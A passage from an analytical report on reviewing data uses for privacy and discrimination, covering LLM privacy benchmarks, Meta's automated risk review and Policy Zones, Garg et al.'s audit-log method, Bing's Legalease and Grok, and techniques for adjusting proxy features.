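*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), a thesis that includes Lan et al.'s work, argues that testing on benchmarks derived from human feedback ensures the approach's validity. Human labels are better than none, but agreement with them mainly shows that a model can predict what the labellers would say. In *Privacy Awareness for Information-Sharing Assistants*, Ghalebikesabi et al. (2025) report strong results for models that reason about contextual integrity before filling in web forms. According to Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, eight annotators had judged what was appropriate. If those eight shared a blind spot, a model would score best by reproducing it. The labels also depend on how the researchers put the question, as Balagopalan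 and colleagues' experiment with dress codes and dogs showed.

Models are also most likely to agree with people on the cases that least need review. Suppose nearly all the cases in a benchmark are as clear as whether to tell a financial adviser about hypertension, and a model matches the majority on 95% of the benchmark. A reviewer's queue contains more cases like the advertisement that depends on family size, where thoughtful people disagree. The model's record on the clear cases is little guide to how it would handle these, and if people split evenly, there may be no majority to match.

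### Wording, culture and missing facts

A model's verdict can depend on the wording of the question. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu cite their own experiments, in which models changed their ratings of the same flow when the researchers paraphrased the prompt or rearranged the answer scale. Models may also prefer whichever option comes first. None of the nine works they reviewed controlled for paraphrasing or answer order, so different wording might have changed some of the published scores.

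They suggest asking the model the same question in several wordings and accepting only a verdict that it gives in a large majority of them. If a model approved a use in six of ten wordings and rejected it in four, the company would have no verdict and could send the case to a person. But repetition can't correct a mistake that the model makes in every wording. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that if a model decides who ought to receive a document, the system's decisions will vary as the model's do. The alternative is for people to settle the norm beforehand and use software only to enforce it. That gives consistent results, but people again face the difficulty of judging unforeseen uses in advance.

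There is less evidence about how well models handle cultural differences. Norms vary between countries and communities, but PrivacyLens drew many of its cases from American laws on health, education and finance, and CIMemories drew its characters from Westin's surveys, which were also American. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that a model would judge well for an Indonesian advertiser deciding whether to use people's religion.

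Even a model with perfect judgment may lack the facts it needs. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) points out that no observer, human or computer, can make these judgments without information beyond the text of a conversation. A human reviewer who lacks such facts, as in the postpartum depression example, can ask for them, but a model that works only from a prompt has to rely on the prompt's writer to include them.

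### Meta's risk review

Meta has automated much of its own review. People used to assess almost every new feature for risks such as privacy violations and harm to minors, and had to approve it before release. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (May 2025) reported from internal documents that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire, usually receive an "instant decision" listing the risks and what to do about them, and then confirm that it had met the requirements. People would still review some projects, but no longer by default.

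Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle new and complex issues, and that it was auditing the automated decisions. The documents showed that it was also considering automation in areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. Decisions about products and data in the European Union would remain with Meta's headquarters in Ireland.

Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed NPR's account in an interview with IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. He said people wrote down decisions they could make ahead of time, such as rules for deleting data, and the system applied them. Anything the system flagged, or that the rules didn't cover, went to a person. If so, the software mostly applied written rules, and people made the judgments when they wrote them. Sherman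 confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decisions, so the disagreement is mainly about how much the system did beyond applying written rules.

In *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, argue that software can't do this work at all. In their view, a risk assessment has to consider who will use a product, whom it will affect and how people might misuse it, whereas AI only repeats patterns from its training. A model trained on Meta's past approvals would also learn Meta's tolerance for harm.

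The claim that AI can't identify new risks is too strong, because Arcuschin and colleagues' pipeline found unexpected biases. The point about past approvals is better, though Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji don't show that Meta trained a system on them. It could also apply to Sherman's written rules if they recorded old decisions that were too lenient. EPIC also argues that Meta's leaders set its policies, so they remain accountable for the results whatever system does the assessments and however capable it is.

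In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. Michel Protti, its chief compliance and privacy officer for product, told staff in a memo that automation had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes" and that some areas no longer needed as many roles, as quoted by Molla in *Meta says it’s replacing jobs with tech in new round of layoffs*. Protti did not say how many jobs were cut, but The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), citing the New York Times, reported that more than 100 employees lost their jobs and that most of them had reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks. GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce* adds that Meta merged its security and privacy function into a new compliance group.

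*How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta* (Protti, 2026) is Meta's own account, published in March 2026, of how it uses AI in risk review. The company conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year. AI fills in documents, finds the relevant legal requirements and scans proposals for problems while engineers are still writing the code. In most cases it does "a first pass", and experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new or serious issues. Protti writes that AI strengthens human judgment and doesn't replace it, but also that Meta wants manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default".

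Both statements can be true of different cases. An expert freed from hours of forms may now think harder about a difficult product, while a product the system classifies as routine gets less human attention than before. Protti claims "dramatically better outcomes" but gives no figures. It would help to know how often Meta's audits overturned an automated approval, or how many problems emerged after launch in features that no person had reviewed.

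*Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports Meta's claim, made in November 2026, that its newer AI systems for moderating posts made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Meta employees told the Guardian that the systems had trouble with nuance, especially outside English, and that wrongly removed posts had become harder to restore. These accounts may both be accurate, because average results can improve while results in some languages get worse. Moderation is a related job, but it applies Meta's written rules to posts one at a time, so doing it well isn't good evidence that software can judge new products.

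Meta has also scaled back its plans for automation elsewhere. A Reuters investigation, summarised in The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*, found that the company had planned to replace much of its employees' work with AI agents in 2026 but abandoned the most aggressive part of the plan when the technology fell short.

### Who decides that a case is low-risk?

Meta's defence relies heavily on the label "low-risk". Someone has to apply that label before human review or in place of it. Doing so is already part of the appropriateness judgment, because it means deciding that the likely harms are small or familiar enough to need no discussion.

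Sorting cases makes sense because no company could give tens of thousands of projects equal attention, and lenders use risk ratings for the same reason. But sorting becomes a problem when it depends on facts that nobody has checked. For example, a questionnaire might ask a retailer's product team whether a feature uses health data. The team honestly answers no, because the feature uses only purchase records, and the system approves it. If the model behind the feature infers from those purchases which customers are pregnant, no one will look at the use that most needed review.

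The team may also have a reason not to look too closely. NPR reported that Meta's product teams would decide in many cases whether to ask for a manual review, and that Meta evaluates them partly on how quickly they launch products. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told NPR that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks. Sherman would reply that the system itself sends uncovered issues to people, but it can do so only if it detects them from the team's answers to a questionnaire.

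In an invented example, a company has 10,000 projects a year, and 200 of them contain an inappropriate use. The questionnaire sends 1,000 projects to human reviewers, including 160 of the 200. The reviewers catch 70% of the 160, so they stop 112 and miss 48. The other 40 launch without human review. Better training could help the reviewers catch more of the 160, but it would not help with the 40 they never see.

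One remedy is to sort projects by measurements instead of by the team's description. A company could first search each model for proxies, then send every witness for a protected information type to a human reviewer. That would catch the retailer's pregnancy inference if pregnancy was on the list of protected types and the association and influence reached the thresholds. The people who chose the list and thresholds would be doing part of the sorting, but for all projects at once and without a launch date of their own to meet.

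A company could also let a language model do the sorting and have people review any case where the verdict changed between wordings. This would catch uncertain verdicts but miss consistent mistakes. If the model tended to accept any plausible business need, it would approve projects that cited one under every wording, and reviewers would never see them.

Whatever does the sorting, someone independent of the product team should check a random sample of the cases labelled low-risk. Small samples can be falsely reassuring. If the company in the example audited 300 of its 9,000 automated approvals, the sample would have about a one-in-four chance of containing none of the 40 bad ones. The company would have to audit about 650 to have a 95% chance of including at least one. The auditors would still have to recognise that approval as bad.

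## How is the review built into a data-processing system?

Auditors usually check past decisions using a log, a system's record of its own actions. A log can show that a hospital sent a patient's file to another doctor on Tuesday, but not whether the hospital had a good medical reason. To support review, a system has to split each rule into questions that software can answer from records and questions that need a person.

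### Splitting a rule in two

In *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, Garg, Jia and Datta (2011) worked out how to combine automated detection with human review to enforce privacy laws. Commercial tools could already flag suspicious entries in a log, but they didn't help auditors decide which were real violations.

Like Barth and colleagues, they write each rule in temporal logic. They then classify its basic statements, called predicates, as *objective* or *subjective*. Software can check objective predicates, such as whether the hospital sent a message, but subjective ones, such as whether the hospital believed a death was suspicious, need human input.

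The log gives every statement one of three values: true, false or unknown. Subjective statements start as unknown, and so do objective ones that the log doesn't cover, such as future events or facts held in another office. A procedure called *reduce* replaces each known statement with its value, simplifies the rule and returns the part it couldn't settle. When someone answers a question or the log grows, the procedure runs again on that remainder. Garg and colleagues prove that each run terminates, that the remainder is equivalent to the original rule, and that it contains no statement the log could already settle.

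In their medical example, a hospital may send a patient's health information only if the recipient is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if the patient has already consented. In simplified notation, the rule is

(recipient is the patient's doctor AND purpose is treatment) OR patient consented

Whether a stated purpose counts as treatment is subjective. Suppose A sends B a message about C's medication and gives the purpose as "test". The first row below follows the paper's worked example of a violation, and the other rows change the facts.

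| What the log shows | The rule after *reduce* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| B is not C's doctor, and C never consented | (false AND unknown) OR false = false | Violation |
| B is C's doctor, and C never consented | (true AND unknown) OR false = unknown | A person decides whether a test is treatment |
| C consented beforehand | true | Allowed |

When B is not C's doctor, nobody has to consider whether a test is treatment, because the answer would not change the result. But that result depends on a complete log. If the hospital keeps some consent forms on paper, C's consent is unknown rather than false, and the software can't report a violation.

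Some rules take several rounds of checking. In another example, an organisation has to answer a patient's request for her own records as soon as feasible and within 30 days. Alice asks on day 3, and Bob from the records department replies on day 11. The software confirms Bob's role and that he met the deadline. An auditor still has to check whether the message contained Alice's record and whether Bob could have replied sooner.

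Garg and colleagues estimated how much of this work software could do under HIPAA, the main American law on health privacy. In their version, the law's 84 clauses on sending information contain 881 basic statements, 578 of them subjective, so software could at first check only about a third. They judged that a little design work, such as standardising message formats, would make another 402 checkable, bringing the share to 80%. Software could then check everything in 17 clauses and at least 80% of the statements in another 24. It could check nothing in six clauses.

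These figures come from counting statements on paper, not from running the method on a hospital's logs, so a clause that applies once a year counts as much as one that applies every hour. The statement left for a person to judge may be the one that matters most. In the table's second row, for example, the software settles two of the three statements but still reaches no verdict.

A company could divide the work of applying a rule about proxies between software and a person in the same way. Once the company has chosen thresholds, software can measure whether a step in a model predicts health and affects the output, while a person decides whether the lender needs that information to judge creditworthiness. But an ordinary log records messages and file access, not what a model has inferred, so someone would have to run proxy detection and add its findings.

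### Legalease and Grok at Bing

At Microsoft's search engine Bing, lawyers wrote the privacy policy, and employees called privacy champions interpreted it for each product. Developers then wrote the code, and auditors periodically asked them whether it still complied. A single step could take weeks, partly because people had to find out whom to ask. *Bootstrapping Privacy Compliance in Big Data Systems* (Sen, Guha and colleagues, 2014) describes two tools that automated much of this work.

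*Legalease* is a language for writing policies as prohibitions and permissions with exceptions. An invented rule for a retailer might read:

```
DENY DataType Pregnancy UseForPurpose Advertising
EXCEPT
    ALLOW DataType Pregnancy:OptIn
```

This rule forbids the retailer to use pregnancy data for advertising unless the customer has opted in. Sen and colleagues tested the language on 12 Microsoft employees, mostly privacy champions, who generally had little coding experience. They spent an average of 2.4 minutes on a one-page tutorial and 14 minutes encoding nine policy clauses, and scored 4.65 out of 5 for correctness. The sample was small and participants chose their terms from a list, but the result suggests that the people who interpret a policy could write the rules themselves instead of relying on an engineer to translate.

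*Grok* is a map of the data. It records where each column of each file came from and which programs use it, and labels the type of data, the purpose, where it is stored and the role of whoever has access. The software then checks for combinations of labels that the policy forbids. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Bing was already using Grok before Legalease existed, but writing policies for it was cumbersome.

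The team couldn't ask thousands of developers to label their data, so Grok infers what a column contains from its name. For example, it labels a column called "ClientIP" as containing IP addresses. One person spent a week going through about 150,000 names to write the patterns for this. Early versions made mistakes, such as labeling "emailResponseRate", which is a number, as an email address.

Grok marks these guesses as low-confidence and developers' own labels as high-confidence. Sen and colleagues identified the code whose labels would spread furthest through the map and contacted only the developers who wrote it, to make the best use of people's time. Twelve teams checked an average of 18 items each. With those answers, about 200 in total, the software could give high-confidence labels to 60% of the map, or about 28 million items a day.

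On an average day, Bing ran 77,000 jobs containing 1.1 million distinct lines of code, and 21% of that code changed from one day to the next. Updating the map took 20 minutes a day, and checking four weeks of data use against the whole policy took 10 minutes. Five people built the system from scratch.

This is strong evidence that a company can check a written policy against its data flows at scale, but it doesn't extend to inferred attributes. Sen and colleagues say that Grok can't detect when a program infers sensitive data from ordinary data, unless someone has labelled the result. If a retailer calculates a pregnancy score from purchases and stores it in a column called "segment_7", the rule above won't apply.

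Proxy detection could supply the missing label by finding that "segment_7" predicts pregnancy. A person would confirm the label, and Grok would trace it to every program that used the column. Grok also maps the steps inside programs, so a label could go on a rule that picks out pregnant customers without storing a score.

### Purpose limits at Meta

Meta (2024) describes Policy Zones, a system that checks data flows as programs run. Engineers label data with the purposes it may be used for. The software follows the label wherever the data goes and can block any use the label doesn't allow. Meta had previously put checks at individual points in its code, which people had to keep auditing as the code changed.

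When the software flags a flow, engineers have three options. If the use is allowed, they label the destination too, so that the protection continues. If it isn't allowed, they block it. If the restricted data isn't really used or passed on, they mark the flow as *reclassified*, and the label stops there. When Meta introduces a new rule, the software only logs violations at first, then starts blocking once engineers have dealt with the logged violations.

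The system has grown far larger than Bing's. Meta (2025) reports that Policy Zones controls access to millions of datasets, analyses tens of millions of data flows a day and checks users' consent trillions of times an hour. Meta's *Scaling Privacy Infrastructure for GenAI Product Innovation* (2025) adds that the wider infrastructure supports thousands of small services. These figures measure capacity and don't show how often the labels are right.

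Much of the human judgment goes into reclassification, which keeps a label from spreading to everything derived from the original data. That spread is called label creep. For instance, a table of how many messages people send in each country could inherit every restriction on messaging data. *Policy Zones* (Waye, 2025) lists label creep and managing reclassification among the system's main challenges. Depending on the data, Meta allows reclassification on the basis of a mathematical privacy technique, a safeguard in another system or a routine review by human experts.

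Meta originally tried to write the subtleties into the rules, but engineers struggled to understand why the software had blocked them. It switched to simple labels and now handles the subtleties through reclassification. This is a good practical argument for keeping automated rules simple and handling exceptions separately, but a mistaken reclassification removes the protection from everything downstream. *Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones* (Marsala, 2025) describes other early designs that Meta had to rework, including a single policy for every privacy requirement.

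Policy Zones also covers the training of AI models. A spam filter trained on messaging data inherits that data's label, and the software checks that the filter's purpose is allowed. These checks apply to a model's training data and purpose but don't measure what it infers, so a model could comply with every label and still contain a proxy for health.

More recently, Meta has moved some human review from individual items to rules. In *Privacy-Aware Infrastructure in the AI-Native Era* (2026), language models classify new or ambiguous data, and the company turns the results into fixed rules. People decide the reference labels and approve any new rule that could change how the protections work. Each approval, including a mistaken one, can therefore affect a great deal of data.

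### Wrong labels and closed models

A wrong purpose label can do as much harm as a wrong data label. Grok guesses a job's purpose from the role of the person who runs it. If a fraud analyst runs a job for the advertising team, the software may label it "abuse detection", and a rule against using the data for advertising won't apply. Sen and colleagues couldn't say how many violations they missed, because nobody had a complete set of correct labels. They also offer only weak guarantees against developers who mislabel data on purpose. A company could estimate the errors by having people check a random sample of data, including data the software never flagged.

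Some programs are hard to examine. Meta has had trouble tracking data through code in general-purpose programming languages, so it has kept some of that processing separate from the rest. A lender has a similar problem if it buys a fraud score from a company that treats its model as a trade secret. The lender can treat the whole score as one step and measure its association with race and its influence on loan decisions. If the score is a proxy for race, the reviewer can reject it but can't ask for a narrower change without knowing which part is responsible.

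The vendor could run the detection software itself and give the lender only the witnesses. That would protect most of the vendor's secrets, but the lender would have to trust the vendor to report every witness. An independent auditor with access to the model, like the monitor at Upstart, could check that it had.

### Auditors who need the sensitive data

An auditor needs to know which customers are pregnant to check whether a shop is inferring pregnancy, but collecting that information creates the kind of list the review is supposed to guard against.

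One solution is to test on volunteers. At Target, an auditor could have used the baby-shower registry without inferring anything new about the women in it. But the women had signed up to receive presents, so the auditor should ask their permission first. They may also shop differently from other pregnant customers.

A sample limits the number of people whose data the auditor holds, but it also limits what the auditor can find. If 2% of customers are pregnant, a representative sample of 5,000 contains about 100 pregnant women. That is enough to detect a strong proxy, but not a product that only one in a hundred of them buys.

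Auditors can also estimate the attribute, as American lenders do with race. They then need less sensitive data, but they still need some. For example, Sharma's correction for imperfect estimates requires knowing how often the estimates are wrong, and *Now You See Me Now You Don't* suggests measuring this on people whose group is known.

Whichever method the auditor uses, the audit data needs its own rule. In Legalease, a company could give only the audit team access to the data, and for only one purpose. It could also set a date for deleting the data. The results need protection too, since anyone who reads a witness can learn from it how to predict pregnancy.

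### More flags than reviewers

Sen and colleagues say auditors' time is their bottleneck. The software ranks possible violations by its confidence in the labels, so auditors see the most likely ones first. They spend less time on false alarms, but the ranking doesn't account for harm. An uncertain flag about religion may deserve attention before a certain one about an old email address. A talk at @Scale, an engineering conference, describes *active learning*, which directs reviewers to the examples that would most improve the software, though these aren't necessarily the ones that affect people most.

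Suppose a company gets 40 flags a day and has three reviewers who can each judge eight a day. The backlog grows by 16 a day and passes 1,000 in about 13 working weeks. If flagged uses keep running in the meantime, as they do while Meta's software only logs them, the company has in effect approved them. If the company stops them until someone reviews them, product teams will press the reviewers to hurry.

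A company could instead choose the default by type of attribute. It might block possible uses of health or religion immediately, and let less serious ones run until a deadline. It could also group flags, so that a reviewer judges the same witness only once when it appears in ten models with the same purpose and setting.

### What happens after a verdict

If the reviewer permits a use, the system can continue as before, and the company records the reason. If the reviewer rejects it, the company can remove the feature and retrain the model. But that also removes any legitimate information the feature carried, and retraining can produce a new proxy, as it did in the census experiment. The 2017 repair algorithm instead replaces part of the model with a constant.

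Sharma proposes altering the feature. For example, the length of someone's credit history helps predict repayment but can also reveal their age. A lender could cap the recorded length at 20 years, so that it no longer singles out the oldest applicants but still distinguishes new borrowers from experienced ones.

Sharma's *feature adjuster* automates this idea:

adjusted value = original value + correction based on the person's other features

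During training, the software looks for corrections that make the feature's most revealing region less revealing but stay small. A setting controls the balance between these aims. The software needs data on the protected attribute only during training.

Sharma first tested the adjuster on artificial data in which 20% of people belonged to the protected group. The three strongest proxies had regions where 83% to 95% of people were members. After adjustment, the highest share of members in any region was 40% to 45% with a neural network adjuster and 24% to 28% with a decision tree adjuster. When the features were highly predictive, the adjusted versions kept 68% to 90% of the AUC improvement that the originals had given the model.

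The second test again used the data on Californians' incomes, in which education was a proxy for the category "some other race". The table shows results for the neural network.

| Version of the education feature | Highest share of the group in any region | Improvement in AUC over removal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.4% | 0.0102 |
| Light adjustment | 24.0% | 0.0091 |
| Medium adjustment | 16.1% | 0.0079 |
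| Heavy adjustment | 14.0% | 0.0052 |
| Random noise added | 25.6% | 0.0011 |
| Removed | 11.4% | 0 |

The medium adjustment brought the share most of the way down to the group's share of the population (11.7%) and kept 77% of the improvement. Adding noise did far worse, so the adjuster does more than blur the data. But even before the adjustment, education improved the AUC by only about 0.01, so a lender might reasonably decide that the benefit doesn't justify a complicated adjustment and drop the feature.

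### Does a lower score make a use acceptable?

These tests score the adjusted feature on its own, but the model also receives the other features used to calculate the correction. Suppose an applicant has 20 years of credit history, and the software subtracts six because of their income and number of accounts. The model receives the adjusted value of 14 along with the income and number of accounts, so a flexible enough model could in principle learn the correction and recover the original 20. A company that adjusts a feature should therefore search the whole retrained model for proxies again.

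Even if the search finds nothing, the adjustment may not answer the reviewer's objection. If the objection was that credit history revealed more about age than the lender needed, capping it is a good response. If the objection was that health should play no part in choosing who sees an advertisement, a weaker health signal doesn't help much. A high score can also be acceptable if there is a good enough reason for the use, as lenders believe there is for credit scores.

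Adjustment can also raise new objections. Two applicants with the same education may get different adjusted values because their other details differ, and a lender could find it hard to explain to one of them why their degree counted for less. Sharma doesn't claim that adjusted features comply with every discrimination law, and notes that the law is unsettled on whether developers may use protected data this way.

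### Why verdicts expire

In Garg and colleagues' method, an unknown statement can become true or false, and after that it never changes. This makes sense for facts about the past, such as whether a hospital sent a message on Tuesday. A verdict that a use is acceptable, however, applies only to a particular model, population and purpose, so it should go back to unknown if any of these changes.

New data can turn an old rule into a proxy without anyone changing the code. For example, if a shop expands into a region where only pregnant women buy a certain lotion, a rule that uses purchases of that lotion can become a proxy for pregnancy.

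**Model.** Upstart replaced its model before the monitor had finished analysing it, so a verdict on the old version would have come too late.

Permission to use a depression score to offer help shouldn't extend to using it to set insurance prices. Sen and colleagues' example policy makes a similar distinction by purpose. It bars the use of full IP addresses for advertising but allows it for detecting abuse.

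The standard can also change. An American lender that rejected a feature before July 2026 because of its disparate impact may have applied a test that is no longer in Regulation B.

At Bing, Grok traces when data first appeared, works out the deadline for deleting it, and labels it "expired" two weeks before then. Any use after that creates a task for an auditor. A company could adapt this mechanism by giving each verdict an expiry date, so that someone would review it again even if nobody had noticed a change.

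### A record for the next reviewer

To tell whether a verdict still holds, a later reviewer needs to know what the earlier reviewer saw and why they reached that verdict. The table gives an invented record for the income condition that Datta and colleagues found in a credit card model.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Witness | Model version 14, condition "income at or below $33,315"; association with health 0.12, influence 0.09; tested on 10,000 families in March |
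| Setting | A card company advertising online to people who are not yet customers |
| Purpose | Choosing who sees an offer for a standard credit card |
| Verdict and reasons | Permitted, because income affects whether someone can repay. The reviewer considered the objection that an advertisement is not a loan, but the company would refuse most applicants below this income |
| Decider | The reviewer's name and role, a colleague's written disagreement, and who can overrule them |
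| Conditions | The company may not use the result to set prices, and anyone who doesn't see the offer can still apply |
| Reopen if | Association exceeds 0.15 or influence exceeds 0.12; the purpose, recipients, policy or law changes; someone makes a credible complaint; or 12 months pass |

With this record, a later reviewer could check whether the company refuses most applicants below that income. If it doesn't, the main answer to the objection fails, even if the model hasn't changed. An entry such as "approved, low risk" would give the reviewer little to check.

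American lenders may hesitate to write such records because a plaintiff could use them as evidence of intent to discriminate if they show that a feature correlated with race. But the same records may be the lender's best evidence that it kept the feature for another reason.

Software can detect most of the events that reopen a case, because the scores, the model version and the purpose label are all objective. A person still has to decide whether a complaint is credible or whether a new law affects the verdict.

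These triggers also have to be selective. Otherwise, a company that has 200 permitted uses and retrains its models every week would send 200 old cases back to its reviewers each time. It could let a verdict carry over if the new model contains the same condition, the scores are within the recorded limits and the purpose hasn't changed. The software should compare each new model with the version a person approved, not with last week's, or small weekly increases could take the association from 0.12 to 0.30 without reopening the case.
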